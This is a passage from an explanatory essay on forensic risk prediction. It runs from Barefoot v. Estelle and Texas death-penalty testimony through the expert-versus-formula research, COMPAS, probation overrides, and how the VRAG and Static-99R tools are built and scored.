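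The prosecutor read Holbrook and Grigson a long hypothetical question that set out Barefoot's history and the crime. Holbrook diagnosed Barefoot as a "criminal sociopath" and said he would probably commit further violence, in prison or out. Grigson placed him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopathy and put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". When the defence raised research on the failure of such predictions, Grigson replied that only a small minority of psychiatrists believed it, and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The jury sentenced Barefoot to death after an hour.

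The Association then took the opposite position in a brief to the Supreme Court. It called the unreliability of long-term predictions of danger "an established fact within the profession" and estimated that two out of three were wrong. It added that psychiatric training did not help, since a layman with the relevant statistics could predict at least as well.

The majority did not dispute the estimate, but it let the testimony stand. It observed that nobody had argued that psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". Under the rules of evidence, courts generally admit relevant testimony and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it. The defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call its own, and the majority saw no reason to think this would fail to separate good predictions from bad.

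Blackmun, dissenting, thought jurors could not tell valid predictions from invalid ones when the experts themselves could not. A diagnosis based on intuition is hard to challenge in cross-examination, and a doctor's title makes it persuasive. In one study of commitment cases, even judges accepted psychiatrists' predictions 86.7% of the time. Courts almost always excluded lie-detector results because they feared juries would be too impressed by them, although skilled examiners were right 80% to 90% of the time by a conservative estimate.

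The dissent makes the better argument about juries, but its statistics are less sound. Blackmun wrote that the two psychiatrists had at most a one-in-three chance of being right about Barefoot. That figure came from Monahan and described mentally ill people with a violent past, and most of the research behind it concerned patients who might return to the community. Barefoot faced execution or decades in prison. Researchers had to follow prisoners like him to learn how often such predictions came true.

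### Texas prisoners predicted to be violent

Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* (2004) examined the disciplinary records of 155 prisoners whom juries had sentenced to death after prosecution experts called them dangerous. The organisation represents death-row prisoners. Eight of the 155 (5%) had committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. Another 31 had no disciplinary record, and the rest had committed lesser violations, such as keeping jalapeños or hanging up a sheet as a curtain.

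The organisation's estimate that the experts were wrong 95% of the time overstates their failure. The statutory question in Texas covers criminal violence of any severity, including a blow that leaves a bruise, which the study would not have counted. Many of the prisoners also spent the whole period on death row, where they had little chance to hurt anyone, and 67 had been executed after an average of 12 years.

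The 48 prisoners whose death sentences were later reduced provide a better test. They had been in prison for an average of nearly 22 years, and had either moved to less restrictive prisons or been released. Texas Defender Service reports that many were also compliant and non-assaultive. One, George Clark, came off death row in 1981, worked in the prison library and as a chaplain's assistant, and broke the rules once in 22 years, by hanging a clothesline across his cell.

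Other research cited in *Deadly Speculation* suggests this was to be expected. Follow-ups of two to 56 years in several states found fairly low rates of assault among current and former death-row prisoners. Jonathan Sorensen and Rocky Pilgrim used the records of more than 6,000 convicted murderers in Texas prisons to project behaviour over 40 years, the minimum term for a capital murderer who escaped execution. They estimated that more than 83% would never commit a serious assault and that 0.2% would kill another inmate. These figures alone would have given an expert no grounds for telling a jury that violence in prison was certain.

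Texas still requires juries in capital cases to predict whether the defendant will be dangerous. Legislators added this requirement to the 1973 statute at the last minute, in a committee reconciling two versions of the bill, and never studied whether anyone could make such a prediction. By 2004, 29 of the 38 states with the death penalty did not let juries consider future danger. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Grigson testified in 167 capital cases and continued after state and national professional bodies expelled him for this kind of testimony. In 2016 Texas's highest criminal court halted the execution of Jeffery Wood, who had no history of violence and had not killed anyone, so that he could challenge Grigson's testimony as false and unscientific.

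## Experts and formulas judging the same cases

The Texas experts were badly wrong, but their record doesn't show whether a formula would have done better with the same files. To find out, researchers must compare an expert's and a formula's predictions about the same people with what those people did. The oldest comparison of this kind comes from the Illinois parole system in the 1920s.

### Burgess and the Illinois parole board

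In 1926, prisoners killed a deputy warden while escaping from an Illinois prison. Police then found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission to propose reforms, including the sociologist Ernest Burgess as a member. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) describe how Burgess's contribution to the commission's 1928 report became the first statistical tool that a parole system adopted.

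Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons and listed 21 facts about each, including his age, offence, sentence, previous record and father's nationality. Each man's score was an unweighted count of the facts that put him in a category with a better than average record on parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

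Prison psychiatrists had also predicted whether men would succeed or fail on parole. In his 1954 book, Meehl compared two of them with Burgess's tally. Pollock reproduces the passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht gives the same percentages for the psychiatrists but different ones for the tally.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
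|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's tally, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |

Different cut-offs could explain the discrepancy. Recht's figures are for a rule that predicts success for anyone with at least ten points. A rule that predicts failure only for men with very low scores will be correct for a larger share of those men, but it will also predict success for more men who go on to fail. Meehl's figures show this pattern.

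The tally did at least as well as the better psychiatrist at predicting both success and failure, according to Recht's figures. Meehl's figures show it was slightly worse at predicting success but much better at predicting failure. The tally's task was also harder, because it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case doubtful. Meehl therefore thought it safe to favour the tally.

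The comparison is flawed in the tally's favor, because Burgess tested the tally on men whose outcomes he already knew. Grove and Meehl consider this unimportant because the sample was large and Burgess neither dropped weak factors nor adjusted any weights to fit the results. They also correct Meehl's earlier account, which gave the sample as 1,000 and, by their count, left out a third psychiatrist.

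Historians of the method disagree about Burgess's aims. Recht says he argued for a more liberal parole system, in which a formula would be fairer and less political than the officials it guided. Stevenson and Cox trace his tool to eugenic criminology, the theory that an inferior class of people, defective from birth, commits most crime. Parole boards influenced by this theory tried to separate "normal" offenders, who could reform, from incorrigible ones, whom they held as long as the law allowed. Burgess's report opens with a similar contrast between a "hardened, vicious, and desperate criminal" and a widow's son who gave in to bad company.

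The evidence about Burgess himself is mixed. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although the membership list that Stevenson and Cox cite dates from 1956. Stronger evidence comes from a textbook he co-wrote in 1924, which praised the eugenicist Charles Davenport and quoted his proposal to segregate "defectives" during their reproductive years. But Burgess was best known for attributing crime to disorder in poor city districts, and Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that he wrote little about biological causes. The two accounts are compatible, since a score that identifies which men are safe to release also identifies which to keep in prison. Neither account affects the hit rates, and Stevenson and Cox don't think the tool's origins automatically discredit later tools.

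### Meehl's claim and the later counts

Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that compared experts with formulas, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more accurate. A later critic found a statistical error in the exception, and Grove and Meehl now count that study as a tie.

In one of the cleaner studies, five counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students in 1939. They interviewed each student and had test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A clerk put only the student's rank at school and an aptitude score into an equation based on an earlier class. Despite their additional information, the counsellors were no more accurate than the clerk. Their predictions correlated with women's grades at 0.69 and men's at 0.35, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for the clerk's.

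Meehl was more cautious in 1954 than his reputation suggests. He did not think the studies yet justified a strong general law, and nearly all of them predicted success in training, recovery from severe mental illness or reoffending. Some equations had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people whose outcomes they were used to predict. Others had crude, guessed weights. Meehl also knew little about the clinicians' ability, and only five studies reported individual results, so an exceptionally good clinician could have gone unnoticed.

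In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger count, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 136 earlier studies on topics from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. A method counted as the winner only if it led by at least the equivalent of a 60% hit rate against 50%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a similar meta-analysis in 2006, and Recht reports its results for 48 predictions.

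| | Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 47% | 52% |
| About equal | 47% | 38% |
| Expert more accurate | 6% | 10% |

Grove's team excluded studies in which the formula had information that the expert lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the expert had all the information the formula used, and more. They also excluded some comparisons in which experts could decline to judge difficult cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done. The experts' years of training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. The eight studies in which experts outperformed the formula had no subject or profession in common, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field in which experts reliably do better.

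How strongly these counts favor formulas depends on how one treats the ties. Grove and Meehl count them in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. A psychiatrist could reply that in nearly half of the studies the formula gave no practical gain in accuracy. Ægisdóttir's team called the evidence for formulas "not overwhelming" and urged both sides to be more moderate. They also found that experts who knew the base rate came closer to the formula's accuracy.

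According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, Ægisdóttir's team put the formulas' advantage at 13% overall and 17% for violent or criminal behaviour. The second figure is based on few studies. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better Than Unstructured Judgment?*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) point out that Ægisdóttir's meta-analysis and one other each included ten or fewer studies of offending. The formulas in those studies were statistical models that researchers had built for the purpose, not tools that parole boards or hospitals used. Hundreds of articles on risk assessment have nevertheless cited the two meta-analyses in support of structured methods. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objected in 2014 that courts were relying on studies mostly about other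 matters, such as medical diagnosis and business failure, and that nobody had persuasively shown that tools predict reoffending better than judges do.

### Psychiatric patients and sexual offenders

The best early test of clinicians' predictions of violence took place in a psychiatric emergency department in Pittsburgh, where Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner (1993) asked staff how worried they were that each patient would become violent. They paired 357 patients who had caused concern with 357 who had not, matching them on characteristics such as age, race and sex, and followed both groups for six months in the community. Earlier researchers had mostly counted arrests and returns to hospital, but this team also interviewed the patients and people who knew them, and so learned of violence missing from official records.

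Of the patients who had worried the staff, 53% were violent, compared with 36% of the others, which means the odds of violence were about twice as high in the first group. The staff did better than chance, and the 53% is higher than the "one out of three" that Monahan had reported, partly because violence was counted more fully. The staff's concern was still a weak predictor of violence. Flagging everyone they worried about would have caught about 59% of the violent patients in this sample and wrongly flagged about 42% of the rest.

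The staff predicted violence better than chance for men but not for women, mainly because they did not expect women to be violent. They predicted that 22% of the women would be violent, and 46% were. For men, the figures were 45% and 42%. This was a serious error by experienced professionals, and a study that relied on arrests might have missed it.

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1996) then found that a formula made fewer false positives and fewer misses than the clinicians had with the same patients. The violence it correctly predicted was about as serious as the violence the clinicians predicted, so its lead does not seem to come from counting minor scuffles that clinicians, concerned with serious harm, may ignore. A formula that used only the patients' history of violence was more accurate than the clinicians, and so was one that left that history out, so no single fact that the clinicians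 overlooked can explain the formula's lead.

For sexual offenders, the main evidence is a 2009 meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon, which covered 118 samples and more than 45,000 offenders. Actuarial tools were more accurate than unstructured judgment for sexual, violent and general reoffending. For sexual reoffending, the results convert to AUCs of about 0.68 for actuarial tools designed to predict it and 0.62 for unstructured judgment. Given 100 random pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the tools would correctly rate the reoffender as the higher risk in about six more pairs than unstructured judgment would. Structured professional judgment fell between the two, according to the later review *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism in Online Versus Contact Child Sexual Offending*.

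A gain of six pairs in 100 matters to a prison system that assesses thousands of men, but nobody would notice it in a single case. The comparison is also indirect, because Hanson and Morton-Bourgon took the figures for tools from one set of studies and the figures for experts from another. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences in the offenders or in how long researchers followed them.

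### How sound is the evidence?

By 2011 the American Psychological Association considered the matter settled. In *Coble v. Texas*, a psychiatrist who had not met the defendant for 18 years had told a jury that he was dangerous, relying on unstructured judgment. The Association told the Supreme Court that such testimony was no longer acceptable and that structured tools had a "modest advantage". The Court declined to hear the case, leaving the death sentence in place.

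Ten years later, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues reviewed the evidence for that position. They found nine systematic reviews that compared structured with unstructured predictions of offending, then examined 46 of the underlying studies of unstructured judgment, which covered 11,174 people. All six reviews that drew a conclusion on the question favoured structured methods. But nearly two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws that could have biased their results.

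The most serious flaw is that most of the studies did not measure a clinician's prediction. Only a third recorded an explicit judgment of risk. Others used a general prognosis, or whether the patient had finished treatment, and 41% inferred a judgment from a legal or administrative decision, assuming that anyone recommended for release must have seemed safe. The Baxstrom research has the same weakness. Judges also weigh blame and prison space, so a release decision is a poor guide to how they expect a person to behave.

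Several of the remaining flaws would have made formulas look better than they were. In nine of the ten studies that tested a statistical model, the researchers had not checked it on new people. In a 1994 reanalysis of earlier research, Mossman found an average AUC of 0.89 for models tested on the people used to build them and 0.71 for models tested on others. Clinicians in the same reanalysis scored between 0.64 and 0.71, so testing the formulas on new people removed much of their apparent lead.

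The conditions were also unequal, because researchers completed all the structured tools solely for research, while most of the clinicians were making decisions about real patients. A researcher scoring an old file can't change the outcome, but a psychiatrist who expects an attack may try to prevent it by changing the medication or delaying the discharge. If the patient then stays calm, the psychiatrist's prediction counts as a false positive.

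Viljoen's team still expected risk tools to be more accurate than clinicians. They objected that researchers had claimed more certainty than their studies supported, and that only 12 of the 46 studies had tested a clinician and a risk tool on the same people. They proposed a new meta-analysis limited to direct comparisons and registered its methods in advance.

*Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate than Unstructured Judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, from which the team drew 169 measures of accuracy. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment. This advantage remained after the team accounted for the risk of bias in the studies, and it did not depend on the population, the setting or how researchers measured reoffending.

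This answers the two strongest criticisms in the 2021 review. Differences between samples cannot explain the tools' lead when both methods judge the same people, and that lead does not come only from the worst studies. But direct comparison still does not account for clinicians preventing the violence they predict. The finding also covers only the tools' total scores. With a list such as the HCR-20, the assessor's own final rating could be more or less accurate than the total.

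### Lay people against COMPAS

The most publicised challenge to the tools came from a study of people with no expertise. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) selected 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores and later arrests were known. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which listed age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

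In Dressel and Farid's study, members of the public predicted reoffending correctly about 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Taking a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant raised accuracy to 67%. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also matched COMPAS, so the result reflects the tool's weakness as well as the public's skill.

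The participants had two kinds of help that a judge does not get. They learned after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could adjust for the next, while a parole board rarely gets such feedback. Dressel and Farid had also picked out a handful of relevant facts for them, which is half of what a structured tool does. A judge has to find those facts in a thick file while also considering the defendant's manner in court and the lawyers' arguments.

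Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and varied these conditions. With the original set-up, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. In three other datasets, however, the algorithms were more accurate than people. The gap was especially wide when participants received no feedback. The algorithms also did better than people when both had more risk factors to use.

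Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, accept the 2025 meta-analysis as evidence that tools generally predict better, and describe the experiment by Dressel and Farid as "largely invalid". That description is too strong, because Lin's team reproduced the experiment's main result. But the replication does undermine applying that result to courtrooms. Untrained people can match a commercial tool if someone selects the facts for them and corrects them after every case, which suggests that the usual conditions of expert work are part of the problem. Whether better conditions would make experts as accurate as a good formula depends on why formulas do better.

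### Language models as assessors

A large language model doesn't fit neatly on either side of Meehl's distinction. It is a computer program, but when it reads a file and gives an opinion, it doesn't apply a fixed table of points tied to past reoffending rates. In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), human experts and models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, used the third version of the HCR-20 list to assess the same invented cases.

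The models gave higher overall risk scores than the experts and agreed with one another more closely. They put more weight on a person's history and often recommended stricter management, while the experts put more weight on recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation. In Mark's case, a model would probably give more weight than an expert to the assault at 16 and less to the 18 months of sobriety.

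The study can't show whether the experts or the models were more accurate, because the offenders were invented and have no later conduct to check. Close agreement between assessors isn't evidence of accuracy either, since they may all overrate the same risk factor. The models' higher scores could reflect real dangers that the experts missed, or they could be overestimates that would keep more harmless people locked up. To find out, researchers would have to use the files of real people whose later conduct is known, as Burgess did, give them to both the experts and the models, and make sure that the outcomes weren't in the models' training data.

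## Why formulas do better, and when experts should overrule them

Formulas have usually predicted better than experts who had the same information or more, so the difference must come largely from how experts combine that information. Psychologists have tested several possible causes, mostly on tasks other than predicting crime.

### Inconsistent judgment

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked how much accuracy experts lose by judging similar cases differently. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation to predict their ratings from those scores. The equation used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses, so it could only imitate the psychologist's judgments, but it always gave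 the same rating to patients with the same scores.

The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 25 of 29 cases. On average, the equations' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.31, and the psychologists' own ratings at 0.28. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the equations were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

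The gain is small because copying a judge has a cost as well as a benefit:

Accuracy of the psychologist = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy of the copy = G × Re

Re measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and Rs measures how well one can predict the psychologist's ratings. G is the agreement between those two sums. C measures any skill that a weighted sum can't capture, such as spotting a telling combination of scores. The averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C. With these figures, the copy gains 0.072 by being consistent and loses 0.046 by discarding the extra skill, so the psychologists' inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than their extra skill raised it.

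Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancels out much of the inconsistency, though few hospitals could get that many ratings for every patient. The averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and an equation built to reproduce them did no better.

Legal decisions vary in a similar way. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 21 magistrates who set bail in Harris County, Texas. The outcomes of two similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The cases were similar only in their recorded facts, so some of the differences may have been justified.

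### Weights that hardly matter

Goldberg's result could mean that experts weigh the facts well but apply their weights unevenly. Dawes tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) by comparing the experts' weights with random ones. He and a colleague put the scores on a common scale, fixed only whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

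| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
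| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than either. The copies therefore did well mainly because they were consistent. The judges' own weights added little beyond the right direction for each factor.

Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights rank people similarly. If two factors X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per factor before they beat equal weights on new people. This makes it less surprising that Burgess's unweighted count of 21 factors worked for Illinois parole.

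Someone still has to choose which facts a formula uses, and Dawes thinks experts are good at that. In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings hardly correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

### Missing feedback and distracting details

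Experts could learn to combine facts better if they found out when they were wrong. Parole boards and hospitals seldom find out, and the feedback they do get can mislead them. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it carelessly and receives the poor tip he predicted. Dawes adds that people remember the cases when intuition beat the formula, and suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and count how many were right.

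*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence on feedback. It replicated Dressel and Farid's experiment and found that untrained people did much worse without feedback. Feedback does not close the whole gap between people and formulas, though. In one study in Dawes's table, people estimating the values of ellipses learned the right answer after every trial, and a formula with equal weights still beat them by 0.97 to 0.84.

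Vivid details can also lead an assessor to depart from a sound score. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) gave a short lesson on an actuarial tool for sex offenders to 308 people, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment. The participants then read about an invented man who had raped a colleague. His correct score put him at below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent or sexual offence within five years. Some participants also read details that the tool does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

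| Information given | Set the risk above or below the score |
|---|---|
| Only the facts the tool needs | 48% |
| Irrelevant details from the start | 76% |
| Irrelevant details after scoring | 72% |

About 95% of the departures in each group were upward. Holding back the details until people had completed the tool, a safeguard some researchers recommend, made almost no difference. The man was invented, so the experiment can't show that the higher estimates were wrong. But nearly half the participants distrusted the low score even without the extra details, which suggests the offence itself was enough to make them raise it.

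### Why the group's rate is the best forecast

Recht argues that the usual way of scoring predictions makes it impossible for experts to outperform formulas. His proof starts with people with identical recorded data. An assessor who uses only those data must give them all the same forecast.

Suppose there are 100 such men and 35 of them will be violent. A common penalty for a forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with violence counted as 1 and no violence as 0. If every man receives the forecast p, the average penalty is

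0.35 × (1 − p)² + 0.65 × p².

This penalty is lowest, at 0.2275, when p is 0.35, the group's own rate. Forecasting 20% for everyone gives 0.25, and so does forecasting 50%. An expert who assigns 20% to half of the men and 50% to the other half, without any information that separates them, also gets 0.25, even though those forecasts average 35%, because such inconsistency always raises the penalty under this score.

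Under other scoring rules, the best forecast still depends only on the group's rate and the rule. For example, if only correct yes-or-no answers count, the best answer is "not violent" for all 100 men. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best procedure.

The argument applies to questions with a few possible outcomes, when expert and formula have the same fixed data and the results are judged on average. It also requires the future to resemble the past, because the formula has to estimate the group's rate from earlier cases. Recht warns that such estimates go out of date, sometimes within a few years, and that missing data or badly chosen factors can ruin them. An expert could therefore beat a bad formula, or match a perfect one if she had learned the same rates and applied them consistently. The proof shows only that an expert with the same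 data can't beat predictions based on the true rate. The experiments on inconsistency and feedback help explain why experts usually do worse.

Recht calls the contest between experts and formulas "a rigged game" and accepts many of its critics' objections. Treating a decision as a multiple-choice question about recorded data makes it a task for a machine. A trial judge or family doctor may care about benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares more about their own outcome than about the average. Practitioners who keep deferring to formulas may also lose their expertise. These are good reasons not to leave every decision to a formula, but they don't make an expert's forecast of violence more accurate.

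### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the table. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, but anyone who knows about the injury will put the chance near zero. This doesn't contradict Recht's proof, because the expert has a fact that the formula lacks.

In Mark's case, the equivalent of a broken leg might be a stroke that paralyses him a week before his parole hearing. His actuarial score would stay the same, but any sensible assessor would ignore the score, because the stroke is easy to verify and physically prevents most assaults. A psychiatrist's feeling that his remorse is insincere is a much weaker reason to overrule the score, since the link between apparent remorse and later violence is uncertain.

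Experts often say that a case is an exception, so Meehl proposed keeping count of how often they are right about this. Suppose a table predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on each of 200 Fridays, and it is right on 180. A friend of the professor declares 20 of those Fridays to be exceptions. If the professor stays at home on 16 of the 20, following the friend raises the number of correct predictions to 192. If the friend is only guessing, the professor will probably go to the cinema on 18 of them, and the number falls to 164. The friend has to be right about more than half of the exceptions to improve on the table.

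### Overrides in probation

Many probation services let officers override a tool's result, so researchers can apply Meehl's test. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A 15-factor tool had assigned each person one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, and raised it in about 99% of those cases.

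The officers do not seem to have spotted real exceptions. If they had, the people they moved up should have reoffended more often than their scores implied, but police arrested 15.0% of the people with overrides within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Officers put 17,001 people in the highest level, and 16.9% of them were rearrested. Among people with overrides whom the tool had rated moderate risk, one level lower, 27.9% were rearrested.

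| Reason for override | AUC of the tool's levels | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sex offence | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Officer's discretion | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The worst results came from a policy that allowed officers to raise the risk level of people convicted of sex offences, whatever their score. Officers moved 93% of those they overrode on this ground to the top level, so the adjusted levels were little use for telling them apart. Discretionary overrides, which officers had to justify in writing, did less damage. But more than half of the reasons they gave, such as drug use and criminal history, were already in the score, so the officers were counting the same facts twice.

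Closer supervision might have prevented some offences and so made correct overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues discount this because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures describe the same people, so they had to match whether or not supervision prevented offences. Officers may also have been guarding against rare, serious sex crimes, while the study counted arrests for any offence.

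Canadian research by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, partly addresses that second point by studying overrides of another general tool. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, officers overrode 35.1% of sex offenders' scores and 15.1% of other people's, and the tool became less accurate on every measure of reoffending.

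The pattern is similar elsewhere. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, from Ontario, reports that 15.4% of cases were overridden, 94.1% of them to a higher risk level, and that predictions were generally worse afterwards. Accuracy also fell in a Canadian sample described by Cohen and colleagues, in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, so caution about dangerous people can't fully explain the worse predictions. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Where researchers analysed the overridden people separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593.

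### When discretion helps

The override studies show that officers choose exceptions poorly under current rules, but expert judgment can still add information to a structured assessment. Chevalier (2017) reviewed structured professional judgment and found that experts' final risk ratings predicted about as well as the simple totals of their factor scores, with a significant difference in only 8 of 69 samples. But when Chevalier combined both in one model, a higher expert rating went with roughly double the odds of the predicted outcome among people with the same total (odds ratio 1.96).

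The basis for an override may also matter. In 2007, Karl Hanson and colleagues found that supervising officers disagreed about when to override a sex-offender tool, and that their overrides slightly reduced its accuracy. But accuracy rose when officers based their changes on risk factors from a second tool. Those factors added tested information that the first score lacked, as the broken-leg argument requires.

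Some relevant facts will never be in a database. In the Texas bail study, no simple rule could reproduce about 18% of the magistrates' decisions. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of these and traced every one to a form error, a charge in another county or a detail missing from the data. In two cases that looked alike in the data, one man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. A magistrate should be able to treat those cases differently. But nobody has checked whether the magistrates' exceptions predicted what the defendants did next.

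Cohen and colleagues would keep overrides, partly because officers who can't override a score may falsify it instead, but would make them rare. Developers of such tools suggest limiting overrides to 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%. A limit would reduce the damage, but it wouldn't identify which overrides are sound. To learn that, a service would have to record the new fact behind each override and track whether the person reoffends. This is possible in probation, where people remain in the community, but not when an override keeps someone in prison.

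## How actuarial tools are built and how well they hold up

Assessors use actuarial scores to rank people by risk and to estimate how often people with the same score reoffend. The best-known tools rank people moderately well in most places where researchers have tested them. The reoffending rates they estimate are much less dependable, and few studies check them.

### Building the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide

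Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey built the original VRAG from the records of 618 men whom a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, had treated or assessed. They drew candidate factors from the hospital's files on each man's childhood, adult life, offence and psychiatric history. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) reports that the follow-up lasted 6.8 years on average and counted charges as well as convictions. By that measure, 31% of the men were violent again.

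A statistical analysis narrowed the candidates to 12 factors that predicted violence well in combination. To set the points, the researchers compared the rate of violence in each category of men with the 31% average, and added or subtracted roughly one point for every five percentage points above or below it. Men who were 39 or older at the time of their offence get −5, for example, which implies a rate about 25 percentage points below the average.

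Mark's scores in the table use the points on the State of Tennessee's form, *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*. Some details of his childhood and diagnosis are new.

| Item | Possible points | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents until 16 | −2 or +3 | No, they separated | +3 |
| Problems at elementary school | −1 to +5 | Minor | +2 |
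| Alcohol problems | −1 to +2 | As an adult, in this offence and in an earlier one | +1 |
| Marriage or living with a partner | −2 or +1 | Never | +1 |
| Nonviolent criminal record | −2 to +3 | None | −2 |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | 0 or +3 | No | 0 |
| Age at the offence | −5 to +2 | 32 | −1 |
| Injury to the victim | −2 to +2 | Needed a hospital stay | 0 |
| Female victim | −1 or +1 | No | +1 |
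| Personality disorder | −2 or +3 | No | −2 |
| Schizophrenia | −3 or +1 | No | +1 |
| Score on the Psychopathy Checklist, a rating of personality and antisocial conduct | −3 to +12 | 18 out of 40 | 0 |
| Total | | | +4 |

Mark's total of 4 puts him in the fifth of the nine bands, which covers scores from 0 to 6. In Ontario, 35% of the men in that band were violent again.

Some of the scoring looks perverse. Mark's score would be two points lower if his victim had died, and four points lower if he had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. This is because the weights are based on men from a secure hospital, among whom killers and patients with schizophrenia reoffended less often than the rest. The weights don't show that people who have killed are safer than others in the general population. Mark's two earlier assaults also earn no points of their own, because the form counts only earlier nonviolent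 offences. The revised version, the VRAG-R, counts violent offences too and drops the items on schizophrenia and the victim's injury.

### Scoring a man on Static-99R

Static-99R is a ten-item tool for men who have committed sexual offences. Eight items score 0 or 1, earlier sexual offences score up to 3, and age at release scores from +1 for men under 35 to −3 for men aged 60 or over.

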